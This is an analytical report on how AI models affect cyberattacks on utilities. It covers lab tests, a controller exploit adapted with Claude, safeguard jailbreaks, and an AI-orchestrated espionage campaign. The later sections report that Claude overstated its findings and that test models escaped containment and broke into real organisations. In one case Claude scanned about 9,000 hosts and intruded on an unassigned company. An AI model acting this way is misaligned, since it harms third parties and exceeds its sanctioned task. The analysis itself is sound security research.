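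In summer 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, ran a test that came closer to a water utility. They had Claude Sonnet 4 attack a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, one of several such platforms that the laboratory runs for CISA. They wanted to recreate attacks quickly, see what the plant's defences missed, and repeat the attacks after improving those defences. The laboratory estimated that Claude let them reconstruct an attack in three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

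The researchers had first built software tools that let Claude turn plain instructions into actions on the network, and the three hours seem to leave out the time this took. Anthropic also doesn't report how many runs there were, how many succeeded or whether any of them affected the simulated treatment process. The result supports a claim about speed in one laboratory, but it can't be compared with AISI's success rates.

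In one run, a tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to a different technique for the same job. Anthropic calls this notable resourcefulness. An ordinary script would not have adapted, but the second technique was already known and applied to Windows computers, not to anything specific to water treatment. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in showing that it is useful to defenders. The company says Sonnet 4 is no longer a frontier model, so newer ones might do better.

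### Breaking into a real controller

On 1 September 2026 Forescout, a company that sells network security, published a test of whether Claude could adapt an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, from one WAGO controller to a similar one. Forescout's researchers had discovered the flaw in earlier work and had written a working exploit for the first controller. They gave Claude that exploit, the second controller's internal software and access to the physical device.

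Claude crashed the controller, but took much longer to make it run an attacker's code. Several sessions produced no result because Claude followed false leads. The researchers switched to a more capable version of Claude, told it where to look and helped it interpret the controller's software. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. These figures exclude the earlier stages, and the dollar figure also excludes the researchers' pay. Once the main problem was solved, Claude took only 12 minutes to write two harmless programs that ran on the controller.

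Daniel dos Santos, who leads this research at Forescout, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude needed a researcher's help "to focus on what to exploit and how". Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished faster and more cheaply without AI. The concession is credible because it weakens the report's main warning that AI could make such attacks much easier to repeat. Forescout expects these attacks to take less money and expertise as models improve, but it tested only one exploit on one device, so its own results can't show a trend.

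The researchers then asked Claude to extend the exploit into a program that would let an attacker keep control of the device. One of Claude's attempts permanently destroyed the controller. That would have been a failure for a group like Volt Typhoon, which wants to stay hidden for years, because it would have lost its access and perhaps given itself away. But it might have satisfied hacktivists who want any visible disruption. Forescout doesn't mention any machinery connected to the controller, so the test doesn't show what would have happened to a plant.

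Cybersecurity Dive linked the test to the summer's attacks on water utilities because both involved programmable logic controllers. But neither its article nor Forescout's report says that water utilities use this WAGO model. The attackers who locked utilities out in July are not known to have used a software flaw, and Forescout acknowledges that attackers still have easier ways to disrupt industrial equipment. An exploit like this one doesn't require logging in, so it would be most useful against a controller that an attacker can reach but that has a strong password.

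### How fast the scores rose

AISI's results for Cooling Tower cover only two points in time, a failure in April and three successes in May. There is much more evidence about general hacking skills. AISI measures these partly by time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human expert before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

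In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task AI models can complete, called their time horizon, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, though AISI was unsure whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump. AISI's tests had also become too easy to measure the best models accurately, because both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, and only six of those would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI limits how much text a model can process in these tests, and without that limit the success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

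By July more models could complete the office range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, reports that four publicly released commercial models had done so, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded in 1 of 10. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights later that month. About three months passed between the first success by any model and a success by one that the public would soon be able to download. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models, reaching step 17 on average compared with their 28.5. The assessment gives no results for Cooling Tower.

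Anthropic has since released more capable models. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which publishes its test results, reports that both models match or exceed the earlier Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 solved 47.0% of a set of nine challenges that require coordinating several stages of an attack, compared with 24.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, as quoted by the blogger onyxdigital in *It was in the system card*. These results concern hacking in general, but they suggest that the strongest models of late 2026 would probably succeed at Cooling Tower more often than 3 times in 10. They also show that a leading model could do single hacking tasks easily and still fail about half the time when it had to coordinate a whole attack.

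General hacking skill matters to utilities because many attackers start in the office network. Models that get through office networks more reliably will probably reach control systems more often. These tests don't show whether models are improving as quickly at working out what to do to the physical process.

### What the tests left out

The four tests differ in how close the models came to real equipment and in how much people helped them.

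| Test | Target | Result | Help given | Effect on real equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frenos | None; plans only | Success rates from 5.2% to about 90% | Information about targets | None |
| AISI, Cooling Tower | Simulated control system | 3 of 10 attempts completed | Access to the network | None |
| PNNL | Simulated water treatment plant | Attack reconstructed in three hours; success rate not reported | Tools built by researchers | None reported |
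| Forescout | One real controller | Code ran on the controller after several failed sessions | Existing exploit and expert guidance | Controller destroyed by accident |

In all four tests, the models mainly combined things people already knew. Frenos supplied information about the targets, AISI's experts had built the weaknesses into the range, and the technique Claude switched to at PNNL already existed. On this evidence, AI-assisted attacks do not pass the *method* test. However, the tests were not designed to find out whether models could invent a method, and a model following a route prepared by experts has little reason to look for a new one.

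Forescout's test may have produced an exception. Early on, Claude pointed to a fault in the controller's software other than the one the researchers had in mind. They thought it might be a previously unknown vulnerability and set it aside to investigate separately, so it remains unconfirmed. A new vulnerability would not be surprising, because models have already found new flaws in ordinary software. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, reports several in popular programs.

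The lack of defenders matters more for judging the danger to a utility. AISI's ranges have no security staff or defensive software, so a model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm on a real network. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Sabin that AI agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts. He may be right, but a model's success in these ranges isn't evidence for his claim. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that such tests should include active defenders.

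*AgentCyberRange* offers a little evidence about defences. It tested six AI systems, partly on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, and found that they altered their attack code to get past protections on individual machines. Getting past automatic protection on one machine is easier than staying unnoticed by people watching the whole network. AISI says it is developing ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response.

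A real plant also has operators who can notice a strange reading and switch to manual control, and safety equipment such as interlocks that can stop a pump. The published accounts of the four tests don't describe either intervening. In earlier research, Forescout's experts showed how an attacker could use the WAGO flaw to override a movable bridge's safety system, and reported that this took substantial skill and effort. None of the four tests shows a model doing anything comparable.

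Tests can also make attacks look easier than they are for an AI company's ordinary customers. In the July assessment, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The versions on sale have safeguards meant to block requests for help with attacks. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that one outside team spent roughly 100 hours trying to get past these safeguards and completed only one of the hacking tasks it was set. A second team spent about 16 hours and completed none. Anthropic hired the testers, and the tasks it lists, such as ransomware and data theft, don't include attacks on industrial equipment. Still, the attacker in the Monterrey campaign got past an earlier Claude's refusals in about 40 minutes, so the safeguards may have improved considerably.

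Attackers who can't get past these safeguards could use an open-weight model instead. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the July tests, and an AI company can't ban someone who runs a model on their own computers. But these attackers would be using a weaker model. In a separate test of writing exploits for a web browser, Kimi K3 failed to run code of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models succeeded in an average of 20. It's uncertain how long that gap will last.

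To find out whether a model can cause a chosen physical effect, researchers would have to test it on a realistic plant with working safety equipment and operators who respond. They would also have to report every failed attempt, including any that damaged equipment. PNNL has a simulated water plant that might be suitable.

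## How much time, skill and money does AI save an attacker?

AI saves attackers the most time when they write tools and learn how unfamiliar equipment works. There is much less evidence that it helps them understand a particular plant or test an attack on it, as tailored attacks require. Opportunistic attacks mostly skip those steps, so AI can save a lot of time on them but only a modest amount on tailored attacks.

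### The argument that AI only makes attacks cheaper

Many utilities have had weak passwords, exposed controllers and old software for years. People who see AI-enabled attacks as cheaper, faster versions of old ones argue that these utilities have escaped attack largely because exploiting a weakness takes skilled people's time, and few attackers have enough of it. Language models can now do some of this work quickly and cheaply. Attackers can therefore reach more utilities, and less skilled people can join them, but the openings they use and the kinds of harm they cause stay the same. This argument doesn't depend on models inventing anything new, and investigators have not yet found a case of that in an attack on a utility.

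Dragos bases its version on the Monterrey case, where Claude quickly turned public techniques into working tools. Diana Kelley of the security firm Noma told Sabin that AI lowers the "time, cost, and expertise needed to take advantage of weaknesses that already exist". Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace agreed that attackers gain speed and reach. She added that utilities still have older problems, such as equipment that is hard to update and systems that nobody can simply switch off. All three companies sell security products, and vendors often gain from making a threat sound new. That these vendors call it familiar is therefore some evidence that it is, although they also sell remedies for the familiar weaknesses.

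Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has held a similar view since January 2024, when it judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), it expected AI to make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and attacks more frequent and intense. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, a chapter of its latest annual review (November 2026), NCSC judges that hostile actors' goals are unlikely to change fundamentally but that their speed, scale and efficiency are highly likely to increase.

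When Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, launched the review, he warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale. The NCSC sells nothing, but it issued this warning alongside plans for £130 million of new AI defences.

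Other governments use stronger language. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI was increasing the sophistication of threats as well as their speed and scale. The agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) gives a timeline of months for a fundamental change. In December the NCSC itself published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. But a step change in what models can do is compatible with the cost argument, because a much better model may just do the same jobs much faster.

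The NCSC's figures support the claim that attackers still use old methods. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with attackers exploiting internet-facing applications, sending deceptive messages, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services. These figures cover British organisations of all kinds, not only utilities. They also can't show that AI made the attacks cheaper, because an attacker could have sent the same deceptive email with or without a model.

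### Six costs

**Finding targets.** Attackers could already find exposed controllers cheaply, as the pro-Russia hacktivists did without any reported help from AI. AI may save more time once an attacker is inside a victim's network. Dragos says Claude recognised Monterrey's industrial gateway within hours. It says mapping a network by hand usually takes considerably longer, but doesn't say how much.

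AI also helps attackers use software flaws sooner after they are discovered, according to the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) from ASD, Australia's signals intelligence agency. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports the NCSC's view that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale. This could matter to utilities because they own a lot of old technology and update it slowly. Such help would have saved little in the July 2026 attacks on American water systems, where the attackers are not known to have used a software flaw.

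**Learning the equipment.** A model can explain a controller to someone who would otherwise have to buy one or study its manual. At Monterrey, Claude read the gateway vendor's documentation for an attacker who had shown no knowledge of such systems. The saving depends on what the attacker already knows, so Iranian hackers who have studied American controllers for years would gain less than a criminal who has only broken into office networks.

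The evidence that AI saves attackers time is strongest for tool development. Dragos judged that Claude built tools in hours instead of days or weeks, and US agencies say the attackers who targeted Siemens controllers used AI to revise their scripts rapidly. But a model that is quick with common office software may be slow with unusual hardware. Forescout conceded that its researcher might have adapted the controller exploit faster without Claude.

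None of the known cases shows AI reducing the time, skill or money an attacker needs to learn how a plant's physical process works. The details are in the plant's own documents and its staff's heads, so a model can't have learned them from public text. A model could probably read stolen engineering documents faster than a person, much as GPT-4.1 worked through data from the Mexican tax authority. Someone would still have to steal the documents, which may be out of date or omit how the staff run the plant in practice.

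**Testing.** AI can shorten the time needed to correct code between tests, but the attacker still needs something to test it on. For a tailored attack, that usually means similar equipment in a similar arrangement. AI also can't speed up the physical process being tested, such as a tank that takes six hours to fill. Researchers at PNNL could rebuild an attack quickly partly because they already had a simulated water plant. An opportunist can avoid much of this by experimenting on victims' exposed controllers.

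**Risk of punishment.** The FBI prioritizes arrests and prosecutions in its cyber strategy but concedes that some governments shelter attackers from American police. State hackers and criminals in those countries already faced little risk, so AI can't lower it much. Other attackers may face more risk if they use a commercial AI model, because the company may keep records of their requests.

When the FBI can't arrest attackers, it tries to penalize them in other ways, such as seizing their money and dismantling their tools. Attackers who lose their tools have to build new ones. If AI cuts that work from weeks to hours, losing them becomes a much lighter penalty, even though the chance of arrest hasn't changed.

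An attacker saves money mostly on skilled people's pay, so the savings roughly follow the time saved. Model fees seem small, at about $536 for the last stage of Forescout's test. AI doesn't make test equipment cheaper.

### The slow parts limit the saving

Suppose that AI speeds up a share *s* of the work *k* times. The rest of the work takes as long as before, so the total time falls to

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

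of what it was. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much faster a program will run on more processors. It assumes that the attackers do the jobs one after another.

Two examples with invented numbers show how much an attack's length depends on *s*. In the first, an attack takes 100 days and AI speeds up 60 of them tenfold. Those 60 days become 6 and the other 40 don't change, so the attack takes 46 days. No model, however fast, could reduce the total below 40. In the second, AI speeds up 95 of the 100 days tenfold. Those 95 days become 9.5, so the attack takes 14.5 days.

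| Days that AI speeds up, out of 100 (invented) | Days left after a tenfold speed-up | Days left after a hundredfold speed-up | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 46 | 40.6 | 40 |
| 95 | 14.5 | 5.95 | 5 |

A tailored attack is more like the first example, because learning the process and testing take much of the time. An opportunistic attack is more like the second. The attacker mostly has to find devices, learn how one model of controller works and write a script, and AI can help with at least the last two. A real opportunistic attack may take a few days instead of 100, but the arithmetic is the same. With these numbers, the opportunist becomes almost seven times as fast and the tailored attacker only about twice as fast. Better models would widen the gap, since a hundredfold speed-up would save the tailored attacker only another five days or so.

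Before Ukraine's 2015 blackout, Sandworm spent five months reaching the control systems and another fourteen learning to operate them. If AI had eliminated the first five months and helped with nothing else, it would have shortened the preparation by about a quarter. This rough estimate probably understates what a model could do, because some of the later work would also have involved reading and writing code. But Sandworm later prepared another attack much faster without AI, largely through experience, which speeds up the part of the work where AI's help is least certain.

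The share *s* could grow. If models learned to work out a plant's process from partial information, AI would speed up much more of a tailored attack, and the 40-day limit in the first example would fall. Higher scores in general hacking tests mostly suggest a larger *k*. A larger *s* would matter more for tailored attacks, but there is little evidence about it so far.

The formula also covers only time, and it applies only to people who could have carried out the attack without AI. AI lets some people produce tools they could never have written themselves, and that gain can't be measured in days saved. But they still need every other skill the attack requires. A novice who has excellent tools but doesn't understand the plant still can't carry out a tailored attack. An opportunistic attack may need nothing beyond the tools, which is another reason AI helps opportunists more.

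### How a lower price affects the number of attacks

For an attacker who wants money, an attack is worth attempting if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost. For example, if an extortionist has a 10% chance of getting $100,000 from a hypothetical water utility, an attempt is worth $10,000 on average. That would justify spending $5,000 on the attempt, but not $50,000.

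Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 utilities are worth attacking at the higher price and 200 at the lower one. The number of worthwhile targets has risen tenfold, although the attackers have no new technique and the utilities are no weaker. The rise need not be proportional to the fall in price. If most of the other utilities were worth less than $5,000 to an attacker, cheaper attacks might add only a few targets.

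Attackers also need enough time to reach the extra targets. A team with 1,000 working days could complete 10 attacks at 100 days each, 21 at 46 days each, or 68 at 14.5 days each.

This kind of reasoning also helps explain why many possible attacks never happen. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) consider why most internet users come to no harm even though so many protect themselves badly. They argue that someone who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average across everyone they try, so an attack that works on some people may still not be worth attempting on a large scale. For example, a pet's name is sometimes enough to get into a bank account, but an attacker who researched the pets of a million customers would spend more than they could steal.

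Small water utilities may have had the same sort of protection. An extortionist would have had to work out which equipment mattered to a town's water supply, perhaps for a modest ransom, and then start again at the next town. Florêncio and Herley wrote about internet users in general, but their argument may explain why so many utilities could leave controllers exposed for years without anything happening. That protection might not last, because a language model can do part of the research an attacker needs on each victim.

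An attack is scalable if each additional victim takes the attacker almost no extra work or money. Locking operators out of one model of controller was already scalable without AI. Breaking into an office network and looking for a way into the control system took new work for each victim, because every network is different. If AI agents can adapt to each network with little supervision, some of these break-ins may become nearly as scalable as the controller attacks. The speed of the Monterrey campaign partly supports this, although the attacker compromised several of the victims manually.

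Each successful attack may be worth less to the attacker as attacks become more common. A hacktivist group gets a lot of attention for stopping one town's pump, but would probably get much less after 200 similar attacks. Utilities that have seen their neighbours attacked may also prepare for manual operation and refuse to pay ransoms. The number of attacks could therefore level off well before attackers run out of vulnerable utilities.

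### Weak points in the argument

The argument that AI saves attackers time, skill and money depends on comparing their work with and without AI, but its supporters have mostly observed only the work done with it. Dragos saw how quickly Claude built tools but didn't time a person doing the same job. The national assessments draw partly on secret intelligence, so they may rest on better evidence, but outsiders can't check it. A fair test would give people of similar skill the same task, some with AI and some without, and count failures as well as successes. It would also include the time people lose when a model misleads them, as Claude misled Forescout's researchers. AI could turn out to make attackers slower at some jobs, in which case *k* would be less than 1.

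The predicted increase in attacks is also hard to find so far. Officials point to a surge in the number of flaws that software makers are fixing. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. But Martin reports that experts have not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Attackers may need time to catch up, or defenders may be benefiting first, since each flaw that AI helps to find and fix leaves attackers one fewer to use. Horne expects the rise to come within months.

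Motive is a bigger difficulty for utilities. Hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure in the year before one of Horne's speeches, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. That category includes hospitals and finance as well as water and electricity, and some of the attacks may have been spying. Governments don't need their attacks to be profitable. The calculation can still apply to them if "value" means whatever they hope to gain, but outsiders can't estimate that, and it can change quickly. The war with Iran, for example, probably made disrupting American water supplies much more valuable to Iran within days, whatever the attacks cost.

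Lower costs may also have little effect on a government that already has the access it wants. AI might help a group like Volt Typhoon break into more utilities, but it wouldn't give the group a reason to cut off the power.

The price calculation fits extortionists better. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" (roughly 80 to 90%, by the convention of British intelligence analysts) that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). But a single attack would fulfil the forecast, and it could lock a utility's billing computers without affecting its pumps.

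Cost savings also explain little about the most common attacks on utilities, because exposed devices were already cheap to attack, even for a novice group like Sector16. Suppose AI cut the cost of such an attack from $500 to $50. This would add few targets, since almost any utility was already worth $500 to someone who wanted to attack it. Opportunists may save the largest share of their costs, but the amount saved is small. The spread of these attacks probably depends more on how many devices are left exposed and how many people want to disrupt utilities.

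AI's savings may matter most for attacks between these extremes, which need more work on each victim than a script against exposed controllers but much less knowledge of the plant than a designed blackout. An extortionist might break into a utility's office network, find a way to the control system and threaten to shut it down without understanding the process in detail. Until now, that may have been too much trouble for what a small utility could pay. Claude's failed attempt on the gateway at Monterrey was roughly this kind of attack, though the person using Claude had apparently not planned one. If AI is increasing the number of attacks on utilities, the increase should be clearest among criminals who already know how to break into office networks and had previously left control systems alone.

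## What is the strongest case that something new has begun?

The best-supported argument that something new has begun is that AI models now do most of the work in some intrusions. The evidence comes from attacks and tests on other kinds of organisation, and no public case shows a model altering a utility's equipment without human instruction. Three other arguments are about who can attack a utility, how many utilities attackers can hit at once and how many unknown software flaws they can use. People who make these arguments can accept that AI mainly lowers costs, but they add that a large enough drop may change the threat itself.

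Marin Ivezic, a consultant who used to lead industrial security work at IBM, makes the case most directly in *OT Security in the Age of AI Exploits* (2026). Ivezic argues that attackers can now find flaws at machine speed while plants can repair them only as fast as the physical world allows, and calls the situation "genuinely unprecedented".

### When more becomes different

In January 2003 a worm called Slammer reached most of the vulnerable machines in the world within about ten minutes. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, had existed since the 1980s. Slammer used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier, and the harm it did, mainly clogged networks, was also familiar. But it spread too fast for administrators to notice it and react, which is how they had coped with slower worms.

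The Slammer worm suggests that a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind when it passes a limit on which a defence depends. Until then, twice as many attacks cause roughly twice as much trouble, but past the limit the defence stops working. Anyone who claims that faster or cheaper attacks are a new kind of threat should therefore be able to name the defence that fails and say roughly where its limit lies.

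The limit can also move, as it did when automatic updates and firewalls that are on by default made outbreaks like Slammer rarer. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson, who manages research on sabotage at Idaho National Laboratory, describes three decades in which defenders caught up with each new kind of attack, including botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. He thinks AI may break this pattern because the gap between attackers and defenders may grow too quickly to close. He doesn't measure the gap, but utilities have less room to adapt than most organisations because they can't update a controller automatically while it is running a treatment works.

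### New attackers

Sophisticated attacks on physical equipment used to require both hackers and engineers. Ivezic thinks the hackers were the scarce ones. Tens of thousands of engineers understand how a turbine behaves or what happens when someone overrides an interlock, but few of them could have broken into the control system. Ivezic thinks that if a model can do much of the hacking, any well-resourced group with the right engineering knowledge can attempt attacks that only two or three states could carry out before.

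Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats engineering knowledge as the thing attackers are short of. It argues that AI began to supply it at Monterrey, where Claude explained the importance of an industrial gateway to an attacker who apparently hadn't known it was there.

In September 2026, Anthropic said of hacking in general that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that lone individuals can create threats that were impossible a year earlier, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Anthropic can see how its customers misuse its models, which few outsiders can. But it described the cases in its report as its most notable ones, not as typical misuse.

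The best reply is that unskilled people could already disrupt utilities, and that serious damage still takes knowledge of the process. Sector16 and similar groups got into exposed control screens with no reported help from AI. By contrast, Help Net Security describes an intruder who evidently understood refrigeration and destroyed the compressors at an Israeli food producer by changing the refrigeration system's settings. ZionSiphon's author wanted to sabotage water plants and possibly had a model's help, but the program couldn't affect one. The security company Kaspersky reviewed about forty industrial incidents from the second quarter of 2026 and called many modern attempts on industrial equipment "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

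Claude's suggestion at Monterrey provided only a small part of the knowledge that the food producer's attacker had. Someone can recognise that a gateway matters without knowing which setting will wreck the machinery behind it. Help Net Security's article makes this distinction well in its other examples but largely omits it when discussing Monterrey.

The reply is weaker against Ivezic's version, because an engineer who turns to hacking already has the process knowledge. Vitek Boden, who spilled Maroochy's sewage, already knew the plant. A former contractor with the same grievance would face more obstacles at a better-protected utility today, and a model might help with those. But an engineer who understands turbines in general doesn't necessarily know how a particular station has connected them, and current employees often have legitimate access and don't need to hack. AI would therefore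 most help people who know a plant well but have lost access to it. Nobody knows how many such people want to cause harm, though there are probably very few.

An arrest could provide the evidence to settle this argument. Investigators would need to know what the attacker could do beforehand, what the model contributed and whether the attack affected the physical process. Recovered conversations would show only what the model contributed. Investigators recovered them at Monterrey, but the attacker's background is still unknown.

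Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users are now distinguished by orchestration rather than technical skill. Orchestration means, roughly, organising AI to carry out a series of connected steps. That is also a skill, and people may differ in it as much as they do in programming. The sample leaves out anyone Anthropic failed to catch. If the finding holds more widely, AI is changing which people make capable attackers, but it has not made everyone one.

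### New scale

Utilities have long planned their security on the assumption that few people could carry out a serious attack. Ivezic says most operators worried about ransomware and left attacks with physical consequences to the intelligence agencies. If that assumption fails, many capable attacks could come at once. Kauffman reports that Nick Andersen of CISA expects a "volumetric increase" in activity by both states and criminals. Andersen sums up the change as one of "scope, scale and velocity".

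American water systems would be poorly prepared for AI-enabled attacks. In a CyberScoop commentary, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky (2026) count about 45,000 systems serving 3,300 people or fewer, and say that many lack the money, staff and expertise for effective security. They warn that a broad attack on water could have consequences comparable to a nationwide public health crisis.

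They don't explain how a large number of local failures would add up to a national crisis. One possibility is that attacks could exceed the repair capacity of the outside engineering firms that many water utilities rely on, which is the kind of limit that Slammer exceeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firms in one region can restore three utilities a day. If attackers disable two a day, each utility waits only hours for repairs. Doubling the attacks to four a day makes the queue grow by one utility every day. After 30 days, 30 utilities are waiting, and the last of them will wait another ten days.

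Spare equipment could run out in the same way. At the Israeli food producer, the replacement compressors did not match the originals, so engineers had to spend most of a week reworking the whole system at that one plant. If thirty utilities had equipment destroyed at once, they would compete for the same parts and the same few specialists, and some parts for old equipment may no longer be sold.

However, broad campaigns are not new, and their effects have stayed local. Cyber Av3ngers reached at least 75 controllers in 2023. Help Net Security reports that the network company Cato Networks saw automated attempts to read data from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries between September and November 2025. Reading data does no damage in itself, but attackers could clearly search for targets worldwide without better AI. The attacks of July 2026 were broader than the 2023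 campaign, but they led mainly to pressure losses, some flooding and precautionary advice to boil water.

Manual control explains much of this. Braham's workers restored the water themselves, so the town didn't have to wait for outside help. In the example above, if half the victims could do the same, only two of the four utilities attacked each day would need the engineering firms, and no queue would form. A wave of attacks that destroyed equipment would be harder to absorb because workers can't run a broken pump by hand, so for water, the type of damage may matter more than the number of victims.

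Power stations share a grid, so simultaneous losses of generation at thirty of them reduce a single supply, whereas losses of water pressure in thirty separate towns remain local problems. Even so, CERT Polska judged that losing all 30 of the wind and solar farms attacked in December 2025 would not have destabilised Poland's grid. Attacking a larger or better-chosen set of targets might, but choosing them well would take the kind of knowledge that tailored attacks require.

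Recovery times would indicate whether scale has begun to matter in this way. If utilities hit late in a wave, or in the worst-affected states, took much longer to recover than others with similar damage, responders were probably overstretched. Federal and state officials may already have enough records from July to check this. They would still have to show that AI made the wave larger, which nobody has done for any attack so far.

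### AI agents that run the intrusion

The most detailed account of an AI-run attack is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). It describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic detected in mid-September, that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The report's list of initial targets includes technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but no utilities.

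The group's operators entered a target, and a program they had built gave Claude a series of small technical jobs. Several copies of Claude worked at once, surveying networks, looking for weaknesses, trying stolen passwords and sorting through data. People approved the move from surveying to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what to take. In one example, Claude worked for between one and four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and calls this a fundamental shift in how advanced attackers use AI.

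Outsiders have had little to check that account against. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces that other defenders could look for, and did not explain how it measured the 80 to 90%. Its main evidence of autonomy is the speed of the activity, which reached several operations a second, too fast for a person to have typed each request. But the attackers' own program tracked the attack and moved it from one stage to the next, so some of the apparent autonomy may have come from ordinary software.

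Several details also make the attack look less revolutionary than Anthropic's summary does:

- The tools were mostly standard, freely available ones that legitimate testers use.
- Claude often overstated its findings. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.
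- Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now do the same. But it describes this group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and the group had the skill to build its own system for running the attack.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, since the report advises defenders to use more AI. Andersen thought the attack should alert operators of industrial equipment to the danger, but he still saw it as part of the long fall in the cost of attacks.

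The practice seems to have continued. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports on Anthropic's review of misuse it had disrupted over the previous eight months. Anthropic found that criminals and state hackers were increasingly using AI to carry out large parts of attacks, often with people overseeing it. Gambit's records from Monterrey are better evidence for the same general picture because they include the prompts and commands themselves.

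In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was supposed to find hidden information on a simulated network. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Different Claude models entered the systems of three organisations, mostly by simple means such as exploiting weak passwords. The account doesn't name the organisations or mention a utility.

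In one of these tests, Claude chose a target itself. When it couldn't reach its simulated target, it scanned about 9,000 others on the internet and broke into a company that nobody had told it to attack. It stopped after identifying the company as real, but Anthropic later found that it usually continued when researchers reran the situation. Claude's instructions didn't limit where it could search, so they wouldn't have ruled out a utility.

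In the known hostile cases, however, people still chose the goals. The Chinese group picked its targets and approved the important steps. At Monterrey, Claude picked out the gateway, but a person had already broken into the utility and was looking for things to steal. Even in the tests, Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing anything beyond its assigned task. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos calls OpenAI's case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thinks the same lessons apply to Anthropic's. On this view, a company failed to contain a model it was testing, and ordinary security measures would still have protected the victims.

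The reply is convincing about intentions but less so about consequences, because an attack nobody intended can still harm a utility. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attempt to get in could disrupt them. Unintended harm isn't entirely new. Slammer got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear station in Ohio and disabled a safety display for almost five hours, although nobody had aimed it there and the reactor was offline. But Slammer tried to exploit the same flaw everywhere, while an agent that fails can try something else and may keep going for hours. Anthropic's test runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

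If an agent chose a utility's control system as its target and changed the process it controls, without anyone approving either step, that would settle this argument. Investigators would need the agent's logs to prove it, because the attack might look to the victim like one by a person. AI companies can search their own logs, as Anthropic did. But if attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, investigators might have nothing to search unless the attackers were as careless as the one at Monterrey.

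### New flaws in quantity

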